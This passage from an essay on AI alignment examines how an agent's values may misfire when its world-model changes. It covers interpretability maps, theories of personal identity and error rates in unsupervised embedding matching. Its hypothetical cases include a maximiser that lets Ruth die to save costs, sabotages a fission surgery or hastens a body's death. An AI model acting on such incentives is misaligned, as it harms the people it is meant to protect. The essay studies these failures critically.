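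The proof relies on a layer having far more possible patterns of activity than its inputs produce. The inputs are countable, so the patterns they produce are too, but there are uncountably many patterns of real numbers. φ can therefore translate the patterns in use so that no two share a value in any of the new numbers, and any single number then identifies the whole input. After a swap, the mixed list identifies both the base and the source, which together determine the algorithm's answer. The inverse of φ can send this list to an unused pattern from which the network gives that answer. There are always enough unused patterns, because a small enough change to a pattern doesn't alter the network's answer.

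In a successful swap, the network contributes only the ability to produce each answer. φ contains the algorithm and acts as a lookup table, much as Newman's relation on the spoon, the cup and the lamp was only a list of pairs.

The theorem shows that such a map exists. It doesn't establish whether a program could learn the map from a limited number of examples, or whether the map would work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments.

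### Networks that had learned nothing

Their smallest network had three layers of 16 neurons and, after training, did the matching task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the comparisons. With non-linear maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer gave evidence of where the comparisons were kept.

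They then tried the same network before training, when its weights were random. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of research models, and sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm picks the recipient based on the order in which the names recur. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

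They could also align it with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, but the alignment was less accurate than with the random models. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

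Only one algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. It solves the matching task by storing an exact copy of the first object and leaving all the comparisons to the end. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples could reach over 99% accuracy on those examples, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get above 55% even on the examples it trained on.

Sutter and colleagues found that the network had retained the identity of the first object but squeezed together inputs for which both comparisons give the same results. In the third layer, the closest pair of such inputs was about 45 times closer together than the closest pair with different results. The map probably wasn't powerful enough to separate them. Without that limit, the test could not have failed here, so passing it would have provided no evidence.

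### What linear maps showed instead

In the most useful of these experiments, the researchers chose how the networks worked. The task involved three pairs of objects and could be solved by two algorithms that always give the same answer. "And-Or-And" works out whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, and answers "yes" if either is true. "And-Or" works out whether pair 2 matches and whether at least one of pairs 1 and 3 matches, and answers "yes" if both are true. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use one algorithm and some the other, then tested for both. The table gives approximate accuracies in the layer where they had built in the algorithm.

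| Algorithm built into the network | Type of map | Accuracy for And-Or-And | Accuracy for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | linear | 100% | 75% |
| And-Or | linear | 65% | 100% |
| either | non-linear | near 100% | near 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times. Non-linear maps fitted both algorithms to both networks, so their scores could not show which algorithm each network was using.

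In the largest Pythia model, too, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on the task. But it was sometimes higher, which suggests that even a linear map can itself learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the linear results but admitted that they had no formal justification for doing so.

However, some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its magnitude to store the symbol's position in the sequence. A search limited to linear maps may miss such a variable or choose a linear stand-in. Allowing every map makes the test worthless, and nobody has a principled rule for which non-linear maps to allow.

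### Checking the mapping on new cases

A further test distinguished the trained language model from the random one, even with non-linear maps. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410-million-parameter model, but a non-linear map still aligned it perfectly with the trained model.

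Geiger and colleagues' reply to the theorem centres on this kind of generalisation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every network implements every algorithm, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they doubt that all such mappings explain much. People almost always want to know what the system will do with new inputs, or after more training, rather than understand a fixed set of observed behaviour. The task itself also often has no exact boundary.

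Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match in the same way. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should be able to do the same with arrows that point up or down, once the child can tell them apart. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent "same" represented at most "same" for a limited range of things.

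Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer in a single step. Whether the second pair matches follows from those two values, so a reversible re-description of the circuit contains it as a variable. But changing "first pair matches" in this description requires rewiring the part that computes the final answer. They expect such contrived variables to predict new behaviour poorly, and variables native to the system's own workings to predict it better. In support, they cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

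The reply seems right, but it understates the problem. Geiger and colleagues write that contrived maps were strikingly difficult to learn, but this holds only for the algorithm whose accuracy stayed near 50%. The other algorithms reached high accuracy on networks with random weights, even on test examples that were not used to learn the maps. The new cases therefore have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters, as the unfamiliar names did. A jeweller's concept of diamond would pass any number of tests on more colourless diamonds and still select moissanite. In an ontological crisis, somebody has to guess which differences to test before the agent encounters them.

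### Responses from 2026

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. In one layer, a direction n controls the verb, and we can suppose positive values give "are" and negative values give "is". They add a neuron g that records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but connect its output to nothing, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

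A linear map can still pick the direction halfway between g and n. Suppose n is −0.5 for both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". Swapping the combined direction from the woman's sentence into the man's raises g and n by 1 each, so n becomes 0.5 and the verb changes from "is" to "are". Someone who saw only this swap might conclude that the model uses gender to choose the number of the verb. In this small example, a swap between two sentences about women would expose the mistake, because it changes nothing and the verb stays "is".

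A parasite feature is a match of this kind. It joins a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs. *Parasite Features* reports them in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. An agent's "diamond" variable could go wrong in the same way. It might depend on the label on a jeweller's box and affect the model's predictions about scratching, and so pass many swap tests without tracking diamond.

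According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in a network each of the algorithm's variables is, so locating them takes a further condition that assigns each variable its own block of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can exist between the same two models, and uses only linear maps that never magnify a difference. This restriction would stop a map from moving inputs far apart when the network represents them close together.

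### How much a good fit is worth

A good fit is evidence for a mapping only in proportion to how restricted the search was. Suppose a search can choose among M mappings, all of them wrong, and scores each on n yes-or-no tests. If a wrong mapping passes each test with probability one half, independently of the others, it passes all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance that at least one of the M mappings gets a perfect score is then at most

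M / 2ⁿ.

There are 24 ways to pair four old states with four new ones. With 20 tests, the chance that any of 24 wrong mappings passes them all is at most 1 in 43,000, so a perfect score would be strong evidence. With a million wrong mappings whose results are independent, the chance is about 61%, so a perfect score is weak evidence. Each time the number of wrong mappings doubles, keeping the same bound takes one more test. For an unrestricted φ, no number of tests is enough, because the theorem guarantees a perfect fit.

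Real tests are seldom independent, and it is hard to count the maps that a trained φ could have become. But a designer can measure the same thing by running the search where the right answer is missing. A score of 99% on the trained matching network is less impressive because the same method got over 80% on a random one. The linear result for And-Or-And is more informative, because the rival algorithm reached only about 75% on the same network.

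Suppose a designer trains a flexible φ to find "amount of diamond" in an agent's world-model, and φ passes every swap. The world-model may still contain no such variable, because φ may have learned to recognise diamond in the training scenes by itself. The agent would then pursue whatever φ identifies as diamond, even in unfamiliar scenes where φ's output need not match the amount of diamond. The designer could partly check for this by running the same search on a world-model with random weights, since a similar score there would show that the fit came from φ.

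The restriction also needs a justification other than the score. If a designer starts with linear maps, finds no good match, and allows increasingly flexible ones until something fits, then M includes every map in the largest class the designer was willing to try. The final map may look simple and score very well, but how much evidence that score provides depends on the whole search.

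## Could value for persons turn into value for mere patterns?

A designer who doubts that an agent has found real diamond can test the stone by scratching or weighing it. Checking whether something is a person is harder, because observers who agree about every physical fact can still disagree about whether a person is present. As Dai pointed out, a person is not a basic item in physics. An agent that values people and comes to model the world as physical processes must therefore work out which processes are people.

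The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, gives a reason to think that a value for persons refers to something real. He held that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. Persons still exist on this view, just as nations exist even though a nation consists in people living together on a territory. He contrasted this with the view in some Buddhist texts that there are no persons at all. He thought that kind of view was right about witches, since there were only persecuted women. So a value for persons has a referent, unlike the goal of the medieval machine that hunted witches, but the agent has to specify which arrangements of physical and mental events count as a person.

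Suppose the agent's task is to keep a woman called Ruth alive. A state has utility 1 if she is alive in it and 0 otherwise. A structural mapping matches Ruth to whatever shares her organisation, and the table compares four possible matches.

| Relation to Ruth | Emulation | Replayed recording | Look-up table | Pattern in dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through states like those of her brain, in order | yes | yes | no | only under a mapping made for the purpose |
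| Answers new questions as she would | yes | no | yes | no |
| Has parts that affect one another as hers do | yes, in the simulation | no | no | no |
| Derives from her | yes | yes | yes, if someone worked out the answers from her brain | no |
| Has a living body | no | no | no | no |

### From an emulation to a table of answers

An emulation is a program that simulates Ruth's brain neuron by neuron, based on a scan. If it is accurate, each simulated neuron affects the others as the real one would have, even in conversations that Ruth never had. The emulation would then pass the tests for matching causes and matching parts. But the computer doesn't eat or breathe, and one processor may update thousands of simulated neurons in turn, whereas Ruth's neurons all work at once.

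On some theories of consciousness, that last difference is enough to mean that the person no longer exists. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, review objections to the possibility of digital consciousness, including one from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts cause one another's states. The theory's proponents illustrate it with three devices that count to eight, each made of three on-off units. All three give the same outputs and step through the same cycle of overall states, but their units are connected differently. By the theory's measure, the first is a single whole with a rich causal structure, the second is a single whole with a simpler one, and the third divides into two smaller systems. De Blanc's search would match any of them perfectly with any other, because it compares only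 overall states, transitions and outputs.

A recording preserves much less. Suppose a machine logged the state of every neuron in Ruth's brain on Tuesday and now replays the log. The states appear in the right order, but none of them causes the next. Changing a neuron in one frame doesn't change the following frame, and if someone asks a new question, the recording continues Tuesday's conversation. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, exclude recordings for this reason. They argue that if consciousness is computational, it requires variables that constrain one another, in a system that responds in characteristic ways when someone changes them.

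A serious objection to this requirement is that experience seems to depend on what happens in a brain, not on what would have happened in other circumstances. Campero and colleagues cite the philosopher Colin Klein's example of anaesthetics, which presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have occurred. Blocking neurons that were going to stay silent anyway should make no difference. If so, it is odd that a brain should be conscious, and a replay of the same activity unconscious, because of what the brain could have done but didn't.

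Someone who accepts this can still point to a difference in what actually happens. Each state of the brain produced the next, while the playback machine reads each one from storage. The agent also has a simpler reason to reject the recording. People who want Ruth to stay alive want her to have a future, and a recording of her Tuesday can't continue past that day.

A look-up table can handle new questions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and reads out the next line. A version for Ruth would store the replies she would have given. If a visitor can make any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, the twentieth turn alone needs 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries. The Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so nobody will build one, but the example shows that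 a test of behaviour can fail to detect that a machine is only looking up its replies.

Some structural tests would miss it too. The machine's state is the conversation so far, and a mapping can pair each conversation with the brain state that Ruth would be in after it. Any new remark then moves the machine to the state paired with the brain state Ruth would have reached, and this is true even of remarks that nobody actually makes.

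As with Chalmers's clock and dial, the difference is in how the parts affect one another. Suppose Ruth's grief for her brother affects how she talks about music. A drug that dulled the grief would then change how she talks about both her brother and music. In the table, the lines about her brother and the lines about music are separate entries, so changing one doesn't change the other. Ma and Kanai draw a similar contrast with a Hopfield network, whose units settle together into one of several stored patterns. If one unit is disturbed slightly, the others pull it back, but a larger disturbance can send the whole network into a different pattern. A table of the network's answers has no parts that would respond in either way.

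Somebody would also have to fill in Ruth's table, perhaps by running an emulation of her through every conversation. Anyone who thinks an emulation can be a person should conclude that Ruth was present during those runs but that nobody is present when the machine reads out the results. An agent that values only her answers would treat the two cases the same.

### Patterns in the dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes the idea of a person as a pattern much further. In it, Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself out of order. The program jumps ahead ten seconds and then computes the states in between backwards, but the copy experiences time normally. Durham concludes that the order and location of the states don't matter. On this view, a mind could consist of events scattered through space and time like dust, as long as some way of arranging them makes a coherent sequence.

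*Dust*, a page on a University of York website, objects that nobody could calculate the final state, with its memories of the ten seconds, without first calculating the states that produced those memories. Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, agrees that this would almost certainly be impossible. He suggests the program could instead compute the intermediate states in an obscure code. He also accepts that the experiment proves nothing, since the copy's starting state determines its final state, however the computer calculates it.

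With dust, much as with Putnam's rock, the mapping supplies the only relations that match. No speck causes the next one in the sequence. Egan points out that this objection begs the question, because the theory holds that causality is nothing more than correlation between states. He had heard no convincing refutation on purely logical grounds, but he didn't take the theory very seriously either. If every arrangement of dust that contained a lasting observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those who see uniform laws by billions to one, yet the world we find ourselves in is far more orderly than that.

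A more immediate problem is that an agent that accepted the theory would have no reason to call an ambulance. If the dust already contains Ruth, she is alive in every possible state and the utility is always 1. Readers asked Egan why his characters bother to pursue any goal if versions of them experience everything anyway, and he answered that human nature would keep many people going. A machine that only maximises this utility function has no human nature to motivate it.

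### Was organisation what mattered all along?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning how it responds to inputs and other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, an accurate emulation of Ruth is not a stand-in for her, because her neurons mattered only for what they did. Chalmers defends a principle of this kind, that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences.

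Chalmers's argument imagines surgeons replacing Ruth's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Throughout, she says that she sees vivid colours. If her experience were fading, she would be badly wrong about it while reasoning as well as ever, which Chalmers found hard to believe. This is not a proof, since strange things may be true, but those who reject the argument need to explain when her experience would be lost. Functionalists of this kind need not value every pattern that resembles Ruth. They can reject the recording and the look-up table, because neither has her organisation.

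Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that an emulation leaves out what matters. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and on their account a simulated mind is likewise only a description of a process. They locate consciousness in living organisation, where a network of chemical reactions produces and maintains its own components. They don't rule out an artificial mind, but it would need the right physical dynamics, not just the right program.

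They also argue that a computation exists only relative to an observer. Their example is an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts stands for 1, but "or" if 5 volts stands for 0. Alexander Lerchner made a similar point in 2026 about a changing voltage that someone could read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices. Bishop extends Putnam's example of the rock in his "Dancing with Pixies" argument, concluding that the rock would be conscious if computation were enough for consciousness.

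Ma and Kanai reply that naming a state is different from identifying what it does. Whether 5 volts means 1 or 0, setting one of the gate's inputs to 0 volts will hold its output at 0 volts. Unlike a name, a way of dividing a system into parts can be wrong, because it may predict effects that don't appear when someone intervenes. Ma and Kanai concede that researchers still have to choose the boundaries and parts, guided by theory. Bishop and Nasuto think this concession defeats their reply, since physical facts alone don't determine those choices.

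Ma and Kanai's reply seems good enough to separate an emulation from dust. The computer's voltages would depend on one another in the same pattern whatever anyone called them, while the pattern in the dust disappears without its mapping. But the reply doesn't establish that the emulation is Ruth, or anyone, and Ma and Kanai say that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A simulated chloroplast makes no glucose, because that takes real chemistry. If consciousness depends on biochemistry, an emulation would lack it for the same reason. If it depends on a coarser organisation, an emulation might have it. Their criteria don't settle which is right.

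An agent wouldn't be safe either if its designers sided with the critics and told it to look for metabolism. Ruth's body could go on maintaining itself after her brain had stopped supporting any thought, and yeast maintains itself too. Bishop and Nasuto give reasons why an emulation may lack something important, but they don't offer metabolism as a definition of a person or specify which living processes an agent should value.

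Uncertainty about whether emulations are people gives Ruth only limited protection. If the agent assigns a probability q, less than 1, to an emulation being a person, de Blanc's averaged utility for replacing her with one is q, compared with 1 for keeping the living Ruth, so it keeps her. But suppose its goal is to have as many people as possible, and 1,000 emulations cost as much as supporting one human being. The emulations are then worth 1,000q, compared with 1 for the human. Even if q is only 1%, the agent values them as much as ten people and spends its whole budget on computers to run them.

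### The closest thing to Ruth

A similarity mapping avoids the question of what persons are and looks for whatever is most like Ruth. Robert Nozick worked out a careful version of this idea in his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*. A blog post, *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010), reprints extracts from it. On Nozick's theory, something at a later time is Ruth only if it meets these conditions:

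- It is a continuer of Ruth, which means that its properties grow out of hers and don't merely resemble them.
- It is closer to her than anything else that exists at that time. A tie means that neither candidate is Ruth.
- It is close enough to be her.

The first condition excludes Ruth's identical twin, however alike they are, and a perfect duplicate that random molecules happened to form as she died. It doesn't exclude a chatbot trained on her letters, because the chatbot's phrases come from her. If Ruth dies and leaves nothing else behind, the chatbot may be her closest continuer. Under Nozick's theory, Ruth can still be gone, because the chatbot isn't close enough. A nearest-match mapping with no minimum score would select the chatbot, and the agent would go on protecting its server as it had protected her.

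The theory doesn't fix how to measure closeness. Suppose psychological continuity has a weight of w and bodily continuity a weight of 1 − w. After a stroke, Ruth's body survives with only a fifth of her psychology, and an emulation from an earlier scan has all of her psychology but none of her body. Their scores are

body: 0.2w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.8w

emulation: w.

The emulation is closer if w is above 5/9, and the body is closer if w is below it, so a small change in w around that value can change which one the agent protects. At 5/9 they tie, and by Nozick's rule neither is Ruth. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, stresses that Nozick let people set some of these weights and change them during their lives. An agent would then need to know Ruth's own weights, and ideally would ask her for them before the stroke.

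Even with agreed weights and a sensible minimum, the theory gives a maximiser bad incentives. Suppose Ruth falls ill, and treatment would leave her with a closeness of 0.9 to her earlier self. A rough emulation in storage scores 0.7, and the minimum is 0.6. The emulation is only a copy while Ruth lives, but if she died, nothing closer would exist and the theory would count it as Ruth. The utility is 1 in both cases, so an agent that could save money by withholding the treatment would let her die. Making utility proportional to closeness would help, but treatment would then add only 0.2.

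Fission, in which one person becomes two, is worse. Surgeons transplant each half of Ruth's brain into a new body, and each patient wakes up with all her memories and plans. If both patients are equally close to Ruth, neither is Ruth, and the agent's utility falls to 0. If one patient dies during surgery instead, the other is Ruth and the utility is 1. The agent therefore has a reason to make sure one operation fails.

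Nozick was uneasy about similar cases. If half the brain stays in the old body and the other half goes to a new one, the old body seems closer, but he wondered whether the margin was large enough to make it the same person. He also thought the person could continue in the new body if the old one lived on for a minute after the transplant, but not if it lived on for three years. An agent that followed this rule would have a reason to hurry the old body's death.

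Noonan (1989), in *Personal Identity*, rejects theories on which a rival's existence can decide who someone is. On his view, whether a patient is Ruth should depend only on Ruth and that patient. Nozick defends such theories with a story about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. In his version, three of its twenty members reach Istanbul, hear in 1943 that the others are dead, and declare themselves the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others have been meeting in America all along, and they accept that the American group is the Circle.

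Noonan agrees that they should give up the title. But he thinks they would be discovering which group the name belongs to, and that no group's existence depends on events across the Atlantic. On his approach, both of the patients after Ruth's fission existed before the surgery and shared a past. The extra people this requires are a serious drawback. *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* (Slors 2004) defends Nozick by accepting that facts outside a person can help determine who that person is. On either position, the agent keeps its incentive as long as its utility depends on whether exactly one thing deserves the name "Ruth".

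### Parfit's alternative

Parfit responded to fission by denying that identity is what matters. Ruth can't be identical to both patients, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are plainly two people. Yet her relation to each is as close as it would have been if only one operation had worked. If one success would be as good as survival, a second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which one person can have with two people.

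Lewis agreed that mental continuity matters but held that identity matters too. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit maintained that nobody can consistently hold both views. Nozick thought that someone facing fission could care about both branches as the best available realisation of survival, even though neither would strictly be the same person. He called this looking through "Platonic glasses". Parfit thought it was wishful thinking, perhaps useful but not a rational belief. Cooper defends Nozick by arguing that what a belief symbolises for someone can help to make it rational.

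Parfit's proposal is an improvement for the agent. If the agent values continuity with Ruth, it has no reason to sabotage the second operation. But its designers still have to decide whether two continuers are worth more than one. If two are worth more, and the agent can easily make copies of Ruth, it may make thousands of them.

They also have to decide which causes of continuity count. Parfit thought any cause would do, which would let an emulation inherit what matters about Ruth. But Parfit (1993) noted that someone could accept his argument from fission and still think it important that enough of the brain continues to exist. He attributed to Peter Unger the view that only the brain's continued existence matters, provided it supports minimal psychological functioning. Each patient after the fission has half of Ruth's brain, so that case doesn't decide between these views, but they disagree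 about the emulation, which has none of her brain.

Parfit also thought that some questions about identity have no answer. A series of operations could replace more and more of Ruth's cells with exact duplicates, from none to all. At 30, 50 or 70 per cent, is the resulting person Ruth? Parfit found it hard to believe that a few extra cells could make the difference between her survival and her death. He argued that if we know what happens to the cells and the psychology, the remaining question is about language. Similarly, someone who knows that several trees grow together on a hill learns nothing more about them by hearing that they form a copse.

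But a choice of words can have consequences. If a law protects copses, whether a landowner may cut down a group of trees depends on whether the group counts as a copse. A utility function that protects persons works the same way. The agent's rule for applying the word "person" determines what it protects, even in cases where no further fact could have shown which rule was correct.

### What a new definition of "person" decides

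Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example shows how easily this can happen unnoticed. An agent has met people and objects such as rocks, and its category "person" separates them perfectly. It then learns that people have brains with parts and abilities, and redefines "person" in those terms. For example, it might define a person as something with recursive language, the ability to build sentences inside other sentences.

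| New definition of "person" | Ruth | Rock | Chimpanzee | Newborn baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plans how to reach goals and feels empathy | yes | no | yes | no |
| does both and also uses recursive language | yes | no | no | no |
| has a brain that supports feelings | yes | no | yes | yes |

All three definitions fit everything the agent has met. A search that favors short definitions, or one that scores similarity to a typical adult, will still select one of them. Before the agent has heard of chimpanzees, that choice will determine whether it protects them, and it may also exclude babies. The agent's designers could review its record on Ruth and the rocks and find no errors.

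This problem has the same structure as the one with carbon isotopes, but the stakes are different. Few people would let a programmer settle the moral status of chimpanzees as a detail of the code. As Yudkowsky points out, we could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still have to ask how much to care about it.

He suggested that the agent might be able to separate the formal part of the translation from these moral judgements by identifying borderline cases and asking about them. It could find such cases by keeping several definitions that fit the old examples equally well and looking for things that fit some of the definitions but not others. For example, an agent that had never seen a chimpanzee could notice that only some of its definitions cover a creature that plans and feels empathy but has no recursive language. It could then ask its designers about such a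 creature before choosing a definition.

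## How often do real matching methods choose the wrong counterpart?

Thought experiments about diamonds and persons can show that a mapping may select the wrong thing, but not how often. Researchers have measured how often a similar error occurs in machine learning. A model that processes words, sentences or pictures turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that we can treat as a position in space. Things with similar meanings usually end up close together. Two models trained separately use different coordinates, so knowing where "diamond" is in one doesn't tell us where it is in the other. Several methods are designed to match the two spaces using only the arrangement of the points, without any example pairs. The experimenters know the right pairs, so they can count the mistakes.

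Such a method can make a search error, where the program misses the best-scoring match, or a scoring error, where the best-scoring match is itself wrong. Someone who knows the true match can compare its score with that of the program's answer. If the true match scores better, the search missed a better-scoring match. If it scores worse, even a perfect search would have rejected it. An agent translating its own values can't run this check because it doesn't yet know the true match.

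### Translating words without a dictionary

In 2018, Alexis Conneau and colleagues published a four-step method for building a bilingual dictionary from separate texts in two languages. It assumes that words have roughly the same arrangement in both, so that if "cat" is near "dog" in English, "gato" is near "perro" in Spanish.

1. A standard program learns an embedding for each word, using texts in one language at a time.
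2. A second program learns a matrix that moves the English words into the Spanish space. A third program tries to tell the moved English words from the real Spanish ones, and the second adjusts the matrix to make this as hard as possible.
3. The method collects frequent words that are now each other's closest match, treats them as a small dictionary, and calculates the rotation or reflection that fits them best. It can repeat this step with the improved pairs.
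4. For each English word, it picks the closest Spanish word, after a correction for crowded regions.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the method on languages that Conneau's team had not tested. They compared it with a version that skips the second step and starts from words spelled identically in both languages. The table gives the share of test words for which the top choice was a correct translation.

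| From English to | No example pairs | Starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

The poor results for Greek, Finnish and Estonian were probably mostly search errors, although they make it look as though words in these languages are arranged quite differently from English ones. When the original method was run with different random starting values, about one run in ten did about as well on these languages as on Turkish, so a far better match was available and most runs missed it. The identical spellings helped by giving the search a better place to start, without changing the embeddings.

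For Spanish, the better start added less than one percentage point, so most of the remaining mistakes probably have another cause, although some may be good translations missing from the test dictionary. Søgaard and colleagues also checked whether English and Spanish have the same structure. They took ten random samples of frequent English nouns, linked each noun to its nearest neighbours, and did the same with the Spanish translations. The two networks were isomorphic in only one of the ten samples.

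They then measured how far such networks differ and found a correlation of about 0.89 between this measure and the method's accuracy across language pairs. But they used a dictionary to decide which networks to compare, which limits the measure's use as a warning that a match will fail.

Matching sometimes failed even for English and Spanish. When the two sets of embeddings came from different training algorithms, accuracy fell from 81.9% to zero, although the Spanish embeddings did about equally well on other tests. Accuracy was also close to zero when the texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates in one language and medical documents in the other. This is discouraging for an agent in an ontological crisis, because its new model may well come from both new data and a new way of learning.

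### Words that match everything

The correction in the fourth step deals with hubs, the few points in a space with hundreds of dimensions that become the nearest neighbours of far too many others. If one Spanish word is a hub, a nearest-match mapping will choose it as the translation of many unrelated English words. An agent that translated its values this way could map "diamond", "glass" and "gravel" to the same thing.

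Conneau's team scored each pair of words x and y by

score(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y).

Here cos(x, y) is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The term r(x) is the average similarity between x and its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, and r(y) is the same for y. A hub is close to many words, so its r is high, which lowers its score.

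Suppose "diamond" has a similarity of 0.60 to the correct word, "diamante", and 0.65 to a hub. Without the correction, the method chooses the hub, which is a scoring error. If r is 0.40 for "diamante" and 0.60 for the hub, the corrected scores are 0.80 − r(x) and 0.70 − r(x), so the method chooses "diamante". The correction can also cause errors, because it lowers the score of a correct translation that lies in a crowded region.

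Another solution is to require a one-to-one match, so that no word can be the translation of two others. This gets rid of hubs, but when both sides have the same number of items, a wrong match also takes another item's correct counterpart, so at least two items are matched wrongly.

### Matching pictures with words

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because both kinds of data come from the same reality. If this is right, it might be possible to match a vision model's representations with a language model's without using captions.

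Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. They averaged the embeddings of all the pictures in a category, such as "cat", and separately averaged the embeddings of several short texts about it. Let Xᵢⱼ be the distance between categories i and j in the vision model, and Yᵢⱼ the distance in the language model. The program looks for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

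Cost(π) = Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))².

A search for the best-scoring pairing can end in a local optimum, as Houry and colleagues found with human figures. But ten categories allow only 3,628,800 pairings, so Schnaus and colleagues checked every one. Any mistakes in their results must therefore come from the scoring, not the search.

They used two collections of photographs with the same ten categories, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. The table gives the average share of categories that the best-scoring pairing matched correctly for three of the vision models and two of the language models. A random pairing gets 10% of categories right on average.

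| Vision model | Language model | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | All-Roberta-large-v1 | 100% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 69.5% | 79% |
| DeiT | All-Roberta-large-v1 | 59% | 40% |
| DeiT | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 28.5% | 10% |
| CLIP | All-Roberta-large-v1 | 47% | 80% |
| CLIP | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 20.5% | 50% |

Two of the twelve combinations in the table reach 100% without any captions, which is impressive, but the true pairing was always among the candidates. The other ten fall below 100%, so a wrong pairing must have outscored the true one in at least some runs of each. The scores would not have revealed these errors. On CINIC-10, DeiT with all-mpnet-base-v2 got only one category in ten right at a cost of 0.27, while DINOv2 with All-Roberta-large-v1 got all ten right at a higher cost of 0.46.

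A better search can correct a matching method's errors or add to them, depending on whether the best-scoring pairing is the right one. For DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large-v1 on CIFAR-10, the best-scoring pairing was correct, with a score of 0.32 (lower is better). A standard program called FAQ stopped at an average score of 0.55 and got only 38% of the categories right, but a better search found the correct pairing. For DeiT and all-mpnet-base-v2 on CINIC-10, a program called LocalCKA, which uses a rough approximation to a different measure, reached a score of 0.30 and got 68% right. A perfect search would have improved the score to 0.27 but reduced the accuracy to 10%.

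A wrong pairing affects everything in the category. Schnaus and colleagues also had a program sort unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures into ten groups and then matched the groups with words. With DeiT and All-Roberta-large-v1, the blind pairing labelled 45.4% of the pictures correctly, whereas the correct pairing would have labelled 84.6% correctly.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of categories. For larger problems, the team drew on collections with 100 categories and selected the subsets that the two models represented most alike. Accuracy was often high with fewer than 40 categories and fell as the subsets grew. Selecting these subsets required knowing the true pairing, and an agent can't restrict itself to concepts that are easy to match, because it has to translate whatever it values. The cause of the decline is less clear than in the small tests, because the team's program could prove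 that it had found the best pairing only up to 40 categories in the comparison of search programs.

In all these tests, every category had a counterpart in both models. Schnaus and colleagues give "freedom of speech" as an example of a concept that is likely to appear only in text. A one-to-one method would still pair it with some category of pictures if there were equal numbers of text and picture categories. Similarly, for an agent that hunts witches, such a method might match witches to bacteria.

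### Which concepts change places?

Counts of correct pairs don't reveal which concepts a method confused. It matters a great deal whether an agent that values diamond ends up with moissanite or with trucks. The cost formula itself gives part of the answer. Suppose a program starts from the true pairing and exchanges two concepts, a and b. If we count each pair of concepts once, the cost changes by

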